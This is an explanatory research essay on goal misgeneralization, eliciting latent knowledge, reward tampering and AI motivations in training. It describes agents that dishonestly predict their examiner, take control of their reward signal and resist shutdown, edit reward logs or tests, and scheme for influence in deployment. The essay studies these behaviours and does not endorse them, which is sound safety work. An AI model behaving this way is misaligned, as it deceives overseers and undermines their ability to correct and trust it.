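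If the actor had shared the critic's standard, it would have stopped at the wall. Koch and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through each time, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic had substituted the wall for the coin and the actor had then substituted moving right for the wall.

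The two proxies also have different causal roles. Moving right produced reward in the training levels, while the wall was only a correlate, like the ruler in the skin photographs. If someone had deleted the wall and left the coin where it was, the agent would have earned just as much.

The permeable-wall result needs cautious interpretation because the agent never learned in training what to do beyond the wall, so its behaviour there was as undetermined as its behaviour with a moved coin. But the disagreement weakens the assumption that a trained network has one utility function to discover. It also shows how a single agent could have knowledge of reward that fails to guide its actions. Koch and colleagues note that such a split could cause failures even when the critic has learned to predict the true reward correctly.

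### Corners and colours

The second game is a maze with cheese in it. In training the cheese was always in the top right corner. In the test it could be anywhere, but the agent still went to the corner. The causal structure is the same as in CoinRun, because going to the corner caused reward as long as the cheese was there.

In a graded version of this experiment, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and made the region wider for some agents than for others. Agents trained with wider regions were better at finding the cheese when it lay elsewhere. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares nearest the corner. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to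 the corner diverge at some square. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so neither cheese-seeking nor corner-seeking fully describes its behavior.

Mini and colleagues could predict whether the agent would reach the cheese 82% of the time from three distances (corner to cheese, and fork to cheese measured both along the path and in a straight line). The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the length of the path, which suggests that cheese attracted the agent more when it looked close on the screen. Neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes the agent well, because partial variation in training had led it to pursue one goal in some mazes and the other in others.

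In the third experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line that could be anywhere in the maze, so position was not a cue to the goal. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In an earlier run with different objects, an agent trained on a yellow gem also preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

A causal analysis does not favour either colour or shape as the intended goal. The agent was rewarded for reaching an object that was both yellow and line-shaped, and it never saw whether changing only the colour or only the shape would change the reward. It misgeneralized if the designers wanted it to collect lines, but did what they intended if they wanted it to collect yellow things. The difference lies only in what the designers wanted, so even a perfect causal model of the training game would not contain it.

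Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why the agent favoured colour over shape. They first found a flaw in the original set-up. The game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent could therefore have preferred the gem partly because it sometimes didn't see the line. The researchers redrew the objects, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained another agent, which still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

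The simpler mazes cut the computing time for an agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train more than 1,000 agents and vary the test. When they offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem. Most of this apparent switch from colour to shape has a simpler explanation. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, and the network receives red, green and blue as separate grids of numbers. Agents that had learned to find the yellow line in the red grid went for whatever was bright in that grid, so they chose the gem when the alternative was green. Agents that had learned to use the green grid chose the gem when the alternative was red. On a plain black background, roughly half the agents preferred a red line and half a green one, although their training differed only in the *random seed*, the number that sets the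 network's starting weights and the sequence of levels.

Colour preference is only a partial explanation. An agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for only a little over half of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, and one agent preferred both lines to the gem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape usually influenced its maze agents more than colour did.

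Still, the result changes how the original experiment should be interpreted. People had considered only two goals, "yellow" and "line", but many agents had learned something closer to "bright in the red grid". When training leaves a goal open, the goal could involve any feature the network can pick up, and someone who tests for only two goals will label whatever the agent learned as one of them.

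### When the proxy really does cause the reward

Poor causal understanding could still explain these results. The wall had no effect on the reward, and the corner had one only while the cheese stayed there, so an agent that understood its game properly might have ignored both. The fourth experiment, based on an idea by Matthew Barnett, is harder to explain this way.

The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest, uses up one key and earns a reward. Collecting keys earns no reward by itself. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

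In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that training may have favoured this goal because keys are a more frequent sign of progress than chests.

Some arithmetic shows why training didn't correct it. Each chest uses up one key, so an agent that collects k keys in a maze with c chests can earn at most

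$$R=\min(k,c)$$

With 3 keys and 6 chests, each key raises this maximum by one, from 0 to 3. With 6 keys and 3 chests, the first three keys each raise it by one, but the last three add nothing.

Now compare two agents that both plan perfectly. The first agent's goal is only to open chests. The second agent's goal gives 2 points for each key it collects and 1 point for each chest it opens. Suppose each agent has time for six errands, where an errand is either picking up a key or opening a chest.

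| Maze | Agent that values only chests | Agent that values keys and chests |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 keys, 6 chests | Takes 3 keys, opens 3 chests, earns 3 | Takes 3 keys, opens 3 chests, earns 3 |
| Test: 6 keys, 3 chests | Takes 3 keys, opens 3 chests, earns 3 | Takes 6 keys, opens no chests, earns 0 |

In the training maze, the same plans are optimal for both agents, because opening three chests requires all three keys, and once the second agent has all the keys, the best use of its remaining time is to open chests. This makes the maze a case of goal ambiguity in the strict sense. In the test maze, the second agent scores 12 points by its own standard if it spends all six errands on keys, and 9 if it splits them evenly between keys and chests.

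With time for nine errands, it would also open the three chests, but later. That is closer to what Koch and colleagues saw, since their agent opened chests but took unnecessary detours first.

Both agents can have the same, fully correct causal model. In this model, touching a key adds it to the inventory, a chest opens only for an agent with a key, and opening a chest produces the reward. Like the well-informed follower of the anti-expert, the second agent can still carry out a plan for the test maze that it correctly predicts will earn no reward.

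The key-collecting agent also hasn't confused correlation with causation. Giving an agent in the training maze an extra key, and time to use it, would raise its reward by one. Keys therefore cause reward in training, and the first three also cause reward in the test maze. Causal reward attribution would lead an agent to ignore the wall at the end of a CoinRun level, but it would give keys full credit.

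An agent that cared only about the direct cause of its reward would care about chests and not keys, because extra keys don't change the reward when the number of opened chests is held fixed. This matches the designers' goal only because they happened to want the last step before the reward. Targeting the direct cause would give the wrong goal whenever they wanted something earlier in the causal chain. Applied strictly, the rule doesn't select chests even here, since the last cause of a game's score is the piece of memory that stores it.

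Training distinguishes between the two agents slightly more than the table suggests, because each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1% in these experiments. If each errand takes ten steps, an agent that alternates between keys and chests opens its chests at steps 20, 40 and 60, while one that fetches all three keys first opens them at steps 40, 50 and 60. The delay reduces the second agent's reward by about 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same point about their own version of the game, which has 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes: an agent that also values keys collects them too early but still opens the chests. A perfect training method would eventually favor the first agent because of this 1% difference, but real methods can easily fail to, especially if valuing keys is easier to learn.

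A goal of collecting *only* keys would be easier to catch. An agent with that goal would have no reason to seek out chests and would open only those it happened to walk into. It might still earn a fair amount of reward in a maze crowded with chests, but training would favour any agent that sought them out. The proxies most likely to survive training are those that include enough of the intended goal to earn similar reward.

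### Proxies before and after the goal

Two years before these experiments, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had classified proxies by the direction of causation between the proxy and the intended objective, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wanted to explain how a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that itself searches for the best action according to some internal objective, could have the wrong objective and still look right in training. They used cleaning robots as an example.

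A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible scores well in training, because sweeping cleans them. Given the chance, it will scatter the dust again so that it can keep sweeping. Hubinger and colleagues call this *side-effect alignment*, because pursuing the proxy (sweeping) produces the trained objective (clean floors) as a side effect. A robot whose goal is to have dust inside its vacuum cleaner also cleans the floor in training, because the floor is the easiest source of dust there. If it later finds a potted plant, it will vacuum up the soil. They call this *instrumental alignment*, because achieving the trained objective is a means to the proxy.

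The terms "instrumental" and "side-effect" are easy to confuse, and the game experiments add to the confusion. Koch and colleagues list keys under "instrumental goals", in the sense that keys are used to open chests. Under the 2019 classification, however, a proxy that causes the trained objective is a case of side-effect alignment, so the keys belong in the same category as the sweeping robot. Asking whether the proxy causes what the designers want or results from it is safer than relying on the terms.

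Keys are upstream of chests, and moving right was upstream of touching the coin. Running right also took the agent to the end wall, which was neither upstream nor downstream of the coin. This matches the general pattern in Hubinger and colleagues' account, where a third variable raises both the proxy and the trained objective. None of the four games has a downstream proxy like the dust in the vacuum cleaner. This is a gap in the evidence, because the restated theorem guarantees knowledge of what the designers care about only for downstream proxies.

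Hubinger and colleagues also anticipated the objection that a well-informed agent could work out which variable earns the reward. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the designers reward an agent when the lamp is lit. One agent wants to press the button as often as possible, and another wants as much light as possible. Both could tell from the delay that the light earns the reward, because the reward arrives when the lamp turns on, ten seconds after the press. But the two agents behave identically, so training cannot favour either. The keys-and-chests game contains a similar clue, because it gives a reward when a chest opens and never when the agent picks up a key.

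They add a reason why training might favour an upstream proxy over the intended goal. An agent that cares only about chests has to work out repeatedly that it needs a key first. An agent that likes keys skips that step and can use its limited computation to find a good route. In effect, training has done part of the reasoning in advance and stored the result as a preference. This works only if the proxy reliably leads to reward, so it favours causes of reward over things that merely correlate with it. The effect should matter more in complicated environments, where there is more reasoning to save and there are more proxies to choose from.

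This part of the argument is speculative, and the games can't confirm it. The key-collecting agent fits both this account and the simpler explanation that keys are a more frequent signal. A larger network would also have less need for shortcuts because it has more room for computation. Koch and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models may be less prone to this failure when the true reward is hard to predict.

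### How much the agents understood

The agents in all four experiments remained skilful under new conditions, but skill is easier to establish than understanding. The 2022 paper tried a formal test to distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from merely malfunctioning. The test compares two explanations of a path across a 20-by-20 grid: an agent that heads for a particular square but sometimes moves at random, and a "device" that reacts to whatever is in front of it according to a fixed table. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led reliably to the goal's former location, the same as for paths that led to the goal itself. It gave only 0.07 for paths that wandered after the starting point changed. The researchers constructed these paths by hand, so the result supports the test but is not evidence about the trained agents. The test also needs a list of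 possible goals, and the finding about the red and green grids shows how easily such a list can omit the right one.

Nobody has shown that any of these agents had a correct causal model of its game. Some skill at jumping and a tendency to go right would be enough to produce everything the CoinRun agent did. For the key collector, there is evidence against a correct model. The game displays the agent's collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. An agent that understood the game would know that it already had those keys. Its preference for keys may have been a wrong goal, but trying to reach keys it already had was a factual mistake. Both may have arisen because the network had learned to approach anything that looked like a key.

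The best evidence that one of the agents represented something it did not act on comes from inside the maze network. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 small grids of numbers in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in those 11 grids with the numbers the network produced in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. In many mazes, they could also send the agent to a square they chose by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers.

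The network encoded where the cheese was and often used this information, but it still went to the corner in some mazes. This is a modest, real example of knowledge that doesn't settle the goal. However, knowing where the cheese is is much less than knowing that cheese earns the reward, and the agent had little opportunity to learn that because the cheese and the corner were always close together during training.

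Koch and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, so the agents may not have been searching for the best way to satisfy an internal objective. The experiments show that a trained network can competently pursue a goal other than the intended one, and that details as small as a random seed can influence which goal it pursues. The stronger claim, that this can happen even when the agent's causal model is correct, rests on the theorem and on calculations like the one with six errands, which gives both agents a perfect model from the start. To test that claim in a game, researchers would have to measure an agent's predictions separately from its choices, for instance by checking whether an agent that runs past a moved coin can predict that touching the coin would have earned the reward.

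## An agent trained to answer truthfully that may learn to predict its examiner

The game experiments left open whether an agent with a correct causal model would still pursue the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues approach the question by proof instead. They ask whether developers can train an agent with an accurate model of its environment to report honestly what it knows.

Researchers call this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described it in a 2021 report of the same name from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. They imagined an AI that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. The AI may know about the tampering, but the footage doesn't reveal it.

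A variable is *latent* for someone who cannot observe it directly. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Two parties can also have the same data but differ in how well they interpret it. For example, a drone's AI may infer the shapes of nearby objects from laser scans that a human operator also receives but cannot interpret. Latent variables cause trouble in training because developers can only score answers about them against their own best guess.

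### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it reports the value the agent considers most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat a linesman's mistake, which is honest but not truthful. Another referee overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes. This referee is also honest, but has the wrong causal model.

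If an agent's observations fully determine the answer and its regret is low enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The first condition is demanding. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that robust agents learn accurate causal models. As regret falls, the agent assigns a higher probability to the true answer, and once that probability passes one half, the agent's best guess is correct.

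This seems useful to developers, who can't reward honesty directly because they can't see what the agent believes. They can reward true answers instead, and an agent that wants the reward does best by giving its honest opinion. Economists have long used similar methods to get people to reveal what they know. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you.

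However, auction designers take the bidders' preferences as fixed, and the winner receives the item. Developers who train an AI shape its preferences, and they want it to keep answering honestly after training, when honest answers are no longer rewarded. Whether it does depends on which goal it has acquired by then.

### A proof that training can return the wrong agent

In this theory, an agent is a rule that supplies a policy for every possible intervention σ on the environment. It is *robustly capable* for a utility function on a set of conditions if its policy in each condition is optimal for that function. Suppose a weather-reporting agent learns that the wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". A robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements and from how windy the place usually is.

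Let S be the set of training conditions, U the training objective and Ũ some other utility function. Goal ambiguity means that U and Ũ make the same policies optimal in every condition in S. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if there is some condition σ in which every policy π that is best for Ũ does very badly by U:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]\;\ll\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_{\sigma}[U]$$

where π* is the best policy for U. An agent *misgeneralizes* its goal if it is robustly capable for U throughout training, but under some new conditions it is robustly capable for another utility function and very suboptimal for U.

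This definition is stricter than the behavioural one from Shah and colleagues because it requires perfect performance, so the sphere agent wouldn't meet it. It is also looser in one way, because an agent that had broken down would count as pursuing "another goal", a utility function that scores every outcome the same. The next lemma avoids this problem because it concerns only a utility function that is ambiguous with U in training and substantially diverges from it elsewhere.

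Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may return any agent that is robustly capable for U in training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may return an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof takes five steps:

1. Consider an agent with a correct causal model that chooses the best policy for Ũ under every intervention. Some policy is always best, so such an agent exists, at least as a mathematical object.
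2. In every training condition, this agent's policy is optimal for Ũ. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for U, so the agent gets the highest possible score in training.
3. The training strategy may return any agent with the highest possible score, so it may return this one.
4. Because Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is a condition in which every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. It must lie outside training, since the two utility functions share their best policies in every training condition.
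5. In that condition the agent still chooses the best policy for Ũ. It is fully capable by that standard and does very badly by U.

The agent's causal model is correct from the first step, and no later step depends on a gap in it. The lemma also doesn't need the two conditions that Richens and Everitt's theorem places on the decision problem, and it applies both to systems that only answer questions and to agents that act in the world. But the third step relies on a claim about training methods that may not hold for real ones.

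### A code checker and its engineer

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an agent that judges whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer also judges each piece, and the agent earns a point when its answer matches the engineer's. Later, the agent will face code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer judges all 1,000 training snippets correctly. The agent then checks 1,000 harder snippets, of which 500 are faulty, and the engineer would miss 200 of the faults. Two possible agents both recognize every fault, but one answers honestly while the other always gives the answer it expects from the engineer.

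| Snippets | Agent | Answers that match the engineer | Answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in training | Honest | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 in training | Predicts the engineer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 later | Honest | 800 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 later | Predicts the engineer | 1,000 | 800 |

In training, the two agents always get the same scores. Of the 1,000 later snippets, the agent that predicts the engineer approves 700, and 200 of those are faulty. The definition of substantial divergence sets no threshold for "very suboptimal", so it is debatable whether 200 errors in 1,000 are enough. But on a batch containing only snippets whose faults the engineer misses, this agent would be wrong every time.

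Because the engineer believes those 200 snippets are fine, the agent that predicts the engineer's verdict would look perfect, and the honest agent would seem to raise 200 false alarms. If training continued on the harder snippets with the engineer still scoring the answers, it would penalize the honest agent for its correct answers.

The engineer's verdict causally depends on the truth, so it is the kind of proxy that the four games lacked. The restated theorem about robust agents implies that an agent that can predict the verdict under a wide range of changes will also know about the faults. The agent then has the knowledge its developers want, and a reason to withhold it whenever the engineer would disagree.

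### Near and remote causes of reward

The code's correctness affects the engineer's verdict, and the verdict and the agent's answer together determine the reward. We can test each link by intervention. Suppose the agent has called a training snippet correct, and it is. If a colleague secretly inserts a fault and the agent's answer stays the same, the engineer finds the fault and the reward drops from 1 to 0. If the colleague instead leaves the code alone and talks the engineer into reversing the verdict, the reward also drops from 1 to 0. Both the code's correctness and the verdict are therefore causes of the reward.

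Causal reward attribution would discard a feature such as tidy formatting if tidying a faulty snippet doesn't change the verdict, but it wouldn't rule out either candidate goal.

A stricter search would look for direct effects. Changing the code does not affect the reward if we hold the verdict and the agent's answer fixed, but changing the verdict still does if we hold the code and the answer fixed. So an agent that traces its reward to the nearest cause will settle on the verdict, which is the proxy. In the keys-and-chests game, the same rule happened to lead to the chests, which the designers wanted.

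Choosing the most remote cause as the target would work no better. The correctness of the code has its own causes, such as how much sleep the programmer had, and the developers don't want the agent to report on those. The truth is somewhere in the middle of the causal chain, and it is the right target only because the developers care about it.

### When the examiner makes mistakes

So far the engineer has made no errors in training. Suppose now that the training snippets include some with a subtle fault in how they handle leap years, which the agent always recognizes and the engineer misses with probability m. Each answer then has an expected reward:

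$$\text{“faulty”}: 1-m \qquad\qquad \text{“correct”}: m$$

If m is 0.4, the honest answer still earns more, and the engineer's errors only add noise to the reward. If m is 0.6, the agent earns more by approving code it knows is faulty. Friedl and colleagues call an examiner's mistakes *learnable* when the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth, as it does when m is 0.6. By their Theorem 5.1, if the examiner makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is robustly capable for the training reward is dishonest. Maximizing reward requires matching the verdict, which such an agent knows is sometimes wrong.

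The guarantee covers only agents that earn every available point. If 10 of the 1,000 training snippets have the leap-year fault and m is 0.6, an honest agent earns 994 points on average and an agent that predicts the engineer earns 996. That 0.2% difference could easily be too small to affect real training, just as the 1% lost by collecting keys too early was too small.

The proof also assumes an agent that is robust throughout the environment. An agent that is optimal only in the training conditions might share the engineer's blind spot and give wrong answers that it believes. Or it might learn to tell the truth about everything except leap years. In either case, developers who reward mistakes that an agent can learn should not expect an agent with a perfect score to be truthful, but they cannot be sure that it will imitate the engineer on every other subject.

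Theorem 5.2 covers an examiner who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may return the agent that predicts the examiner. This follows from Lemma 1. The environment is ambiguous because answering truthfully and matching the examiner's verdict require the same policies in training, and the two goals diverge under the conditions in which the examiner makes mistakes.

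In the proof, "no mistakes" means only that the examiner's verdict is the one the agent would expect from its own best guess about the truth. Even an engineer who misses leap-year faults 40% of the time meets this definition. The two theorems therefore cover nearly all the possibilities. Honesty is not optimal if training contains learnable mistakes, and if it contains none, predicting the examiner is as optimal as honesty. To escape both theorems on these terms, developers would need an examiner whose mistakes never become predictable under any change to the environment.

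Better feedback is still worth having because, for perfect agents, it turns a certainty into a risk. Developers can also give the examiner better tools, just as Galle's telescope made Neptune observable, and so check answers they previously had to guess. Each such improvement lets them include more conditions in training. Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

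### Does training treat the two agents alike?

Theorem 5.2 depends on indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, whatever agent it starts from, it might return either one as far as the developers know. The *Astral Codex Ten* blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives an informal version, in which an AI with no reason to prefer the truth over its questioner's beliefs chooses between them for inscrutable reasons, or as if by flipping a coin.

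The words "for all the developers know" make this partly a claim about what the developers don't know. A training method that strongly favours honesty would still count as indifferent if nobody had discovered this tendency. So the theorem shows that developers in this position cannot be certain of getting an honest agent, but not how likely they are to get a dishonest one.

In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim more than their theorem establishes. They say that no training strategy with feedback based only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. The two agents behave identically in training, so feedback on behaviour can't distinguish them. But the training method also includes a starting network and a procedure for changing it. Either could favour one of the agents, and a developer who understood this well enough could rely on it. Their conclusion does include the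 condition about indifference, which the abstract omits.

Inductive bias might favour honesty if training prefers simpler solutions. An honest code checker only has to work out whether the code is correct and report the result. An agent that predicts the engineer has to work out both whether the code is correct and what the engineer would notice.

This argument relies on the proofs' assumption that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. A very capable code checker might represent programs using concepts that have no counterpart in the engineer's vocabulary. To answer honestly, it would need to translate those concepts into the engineer's terms, whereas a prediction of the engineer's verdict is already in those terms. Systems trained on human writing have also had plenty of practice predicting what people will say. Whether it is easier to learn to answer honestly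 or to predict the engineer's verdict may well vary between systems. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on how honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

Feedback on the agent's internal states would more directly distinguish an agent that answers truthfully from one that predicts the engineer. When the predicting agent approves a faulty snippet, its network may still contain a representation of the fault. If developers could read that representation, they could reward the agent for reporting the fault. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing this feedback through interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent.

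The difficulty is knowing which representation to reward. Researchers might use the 1,000 snippets that the engineer has checked to train a small program, called a probe, to read the correctness of the code from the network's internal numbers. Correctness and the engineer's verdict are the same on those snippets, so the ambiguity also applies to the probe, which could pick up the network's prediction of the verdict instead. The researchers would need other evidence that they had found the agent's belief about the code, such as how the representation affects the agent's plans when it has to run the code itself.

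### A box that displays how good the world is

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent that keeps learning from reward after deployment would try to take control of the reward signal. In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the display, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The examiner never makes a mistake, so a badly chosen reward can't explain why the agent would try to take control of the signal.

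In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two models that the agent might form. In the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box, and so depends on the state of the world. In the *proximal* model, the reward equals the number that the camera sees. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, but the agent can test them by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1 and rejects the distal model.

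Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument in an essay about existential risk, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In paraphrase, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unfamiliar environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so takes account of what it could gain by learning more.
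3. It does not have a large inductive bias against the proximal model and in favour of the one its designers intended.
4. An experiment to distinguish the two models is possible, and costs little according to either of them.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game that it is possible to win.

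The first four assumptions imply that the agent would put the paper in front of the camera, and the last two imply that doing so would lead to catastrophe. An agent that wants to keep a 1 in the camera's view for as long as possible has a reason to stop people from taking the paper away or switching the agent off. It could always make its reward a little more secure by using more energy and resources, so it would compete with humans who need them to grow food.

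Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. For a system that has only ever seen chess positions, winning at chess is a much simpler explanation of its reward than one involving a computer on Earth and a memory cell that records the result. He expects this to be rare among agents that have to model the real world anyway. In the same essay, he deliberately biased his estimates towards optimism and gave a 25% chance that the assumption would fail for at least 35% of very advanced agents whose developers were not trying to avoid the problem. He gave a 3% chance that it would fail for at least 90% of them.

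This requirement is weaker than indifference. Friedl and colleagues have to assume a training method that does not favour honesty, because their two agents behave identically until training is over. Cohen's agent can start with a moderate preference for the distal model and still abandon it after one easy experiment.

The box example also casts doubt on the idea that an agent can find its intended goal by tracing reward to its true causes. The agent used the piece of paper to change what the camera saw without changing the world or the display, and correctly concluded that the camera's input affects its reward more directly than either of them does. Better causal reasoning would only lead it to even more direct causes of its reward, further along the wire.

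An interviewer from Hear This Idea suggested fixing this by covering the camera a few times during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that a slightly amended proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody has pressed the button, would fit the new data perfectly. That model is a little more complicated than the original, though, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether developers could add enough complications to make an agent ignore it.

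### Does an agent have to want its reward?

Cohen's interviewers also raised an objection associated with the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who argues that a trained agent does not aim at reward. Training uses reward to select some policies over others, and the selected policy may never refer to reward. The interviewers compared this to breeding from the best performer in a litter of dogs, none of which has to know or care about the breeding programme.

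Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what raises its score, then do that in the remaining rounds. He concludes that an agent that earns high reward across many kinds of tasks must deliberately try to earn reward, whatever its deeper motive.

The example shows that such an agent must use reward as *information*, but the agent could still want something else. A cook uses a thermometer to find out when a roast is done, but doesn't want a high reading for its own sake. An agent could likewise want the world to be good and treat its reward as a report on how good the world is. It would then expect a piece of paper in front of the camera to make that report inaccurate, so it would learn nothing new about its goal when the reward jumped to 1.

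The experiment therefore refutes the distal model only as a prediction of reward. That refutation is decisive for an agent that chooses whatever action it predicts will bring the most reward. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized agent that has to infer its goal from such observations, and they point out that no observation could refute the hypothesis that the designers were pleased by the sending of the reward itself. But if the agent allows for faulty reports, no observation of reward could refute the hypothesis that the designers were pleased by the state of the world, either. So the dispute is about which kind of agent training produces, which the causal model of the box and the camera does not settle.

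The comparison with human evolution, which Soares also used, seems to support Turner's side. Cohen replied that evolution is a slow and clumsy training method that tests its products only in the real world. Sperm banks, for example, have not existed long enough for evolution to change what people want. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a good world model could train its agent on imagined situations, including ones where an old proxy stops working, and so remove such proxies much faster. This argument is reasonable for proxies that reduce the agent's reward, but it does not apply to predicting the engineer's verdict, because an agent that does this loses no reward in any situation, real or imagined, that the engineer scores.

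Cohen's argument applies to agents that still receive reward after deployment, while the code checker in Friedl and colleagues' example may have stopped learning. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen doubted that very capable agents would misgeneralize like the ones that ran past a moved coin. An agent that was unsure what earned its reward would try one possibility, see what happened and change its behaviour. That would help in a game where touching the coin still earns reward. But a code checker that kept learning from the engineer could try reporting a fault the engineer had missed, lose a point, and learn to leave such faults out.

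Cohen's proposed remedies mostly limit what the agent can do or how far ahead it plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already described the incentive for an agent to gain power over its own reward. One of Cohen's designs seals the agent in a room with a human operator, who asks questions and gives rewards. The agent tries to maximize only the reward it receives before the operator opens the door, so it gains nothing from influencing the world outside. Cohen accepts that an agent rewarded for answers that seem true to the operator might still try to manipulate the operator into rewarding false ones. The sealed room is meant to confine the damage to the operator's mind, but the agent can still aim at the operator's verdict instead of the truth, just as the code checker could.

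## A coding agent whose reward has many causes

The code checker had a single examiner, but companies usually train coding agents on several signals at once, and the agent could come to want any of them. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to predict what such an agent will pursue. Their example is a language model that writes code over many training episodes. Its reward in each episode is the number of test cases its code passes, plus a score from a *reward model*, a second network that estimates how good a response is.

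### Which motivations training strengthens

Mallen and Shlegeris start from *cognitive patterns*, the computations inside a network that influence its actions. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours whatever actions should bring about some outcome, given what the agent believes. The outcome can be as large as gaining long-term power or as small as closing every opened bracket. Like goals in Shah and colleagues' definition, these motivations are a way to describe behaviour.

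Reduced to a single line, their causal graph looks like this:

$$\text{actions}\to\text{tests passed, reward-model score}\to\text{reward}\to\text{influence in deployment}\to\text{later outcomes}$$

Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that produced highly rewarded actions, so those patterns have more influence in deployment (when people use the finished model).

To predict how a pattern will fare, we work out which actions it would lead to, then follow the arrows to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence in deployment. For motivations there is a shortcut, because an agent that is good at getting an outcome will usually increase some of that outcome's causes. If one of those causes also leads to influence in deployment, training strengthens the motivation to pursue that outcome.

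For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file where developers record its reward. The log has no effect on training. As long as the agent can raise the number only by passing tests, it earns real reward when it does so, and training strengthens the motivation. Once it learns to edit the file directly, pursuing this goal no longer earns it reward. So training can reinforce a goal whose target correlates with selection but doesn't cause it, provided the agent can't change the target independently.

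The same graph can describe the agent's beliefs. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this a reasonable approximation for a capable agent that understands its situation. The agent then has the same correct causal model under every candidate motivation, and the motivations differ only in which variable the agent pursues.

### Different aims with the same score

In this graph, an agent can gain influence in deployment only through reward, so an agent that seeks reward does as well as any agent can. Mallen and Shlegeris include reward-seekers in a wider family of *fitness-seekers*, which want influence in deployment or something shortly before it in the causal chain.

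A *schemer* wants something that comes after selection, such as many paperclips in the distant future. To get it, the schemer needs power, which requires influence in deployment, which in turn requires reward now. It will therefore work for reward as hard as a reward-seeker does. Its goal is downstream of the whole training process, so by the restated theorem, a schemer that is robust for its goal has to understand how training selects it.

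The third possibility is a *kludge*, a mixture of narrower motivations that together earn the maximum reward. One might be to pass tests, including faulty ones, and another might be to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Each motivation only has to correlate with reward in the situations where it affects behaviour. A kludge can also include rules that don't refer to outcomes, such as never tampering with tests when a certain warning is present.

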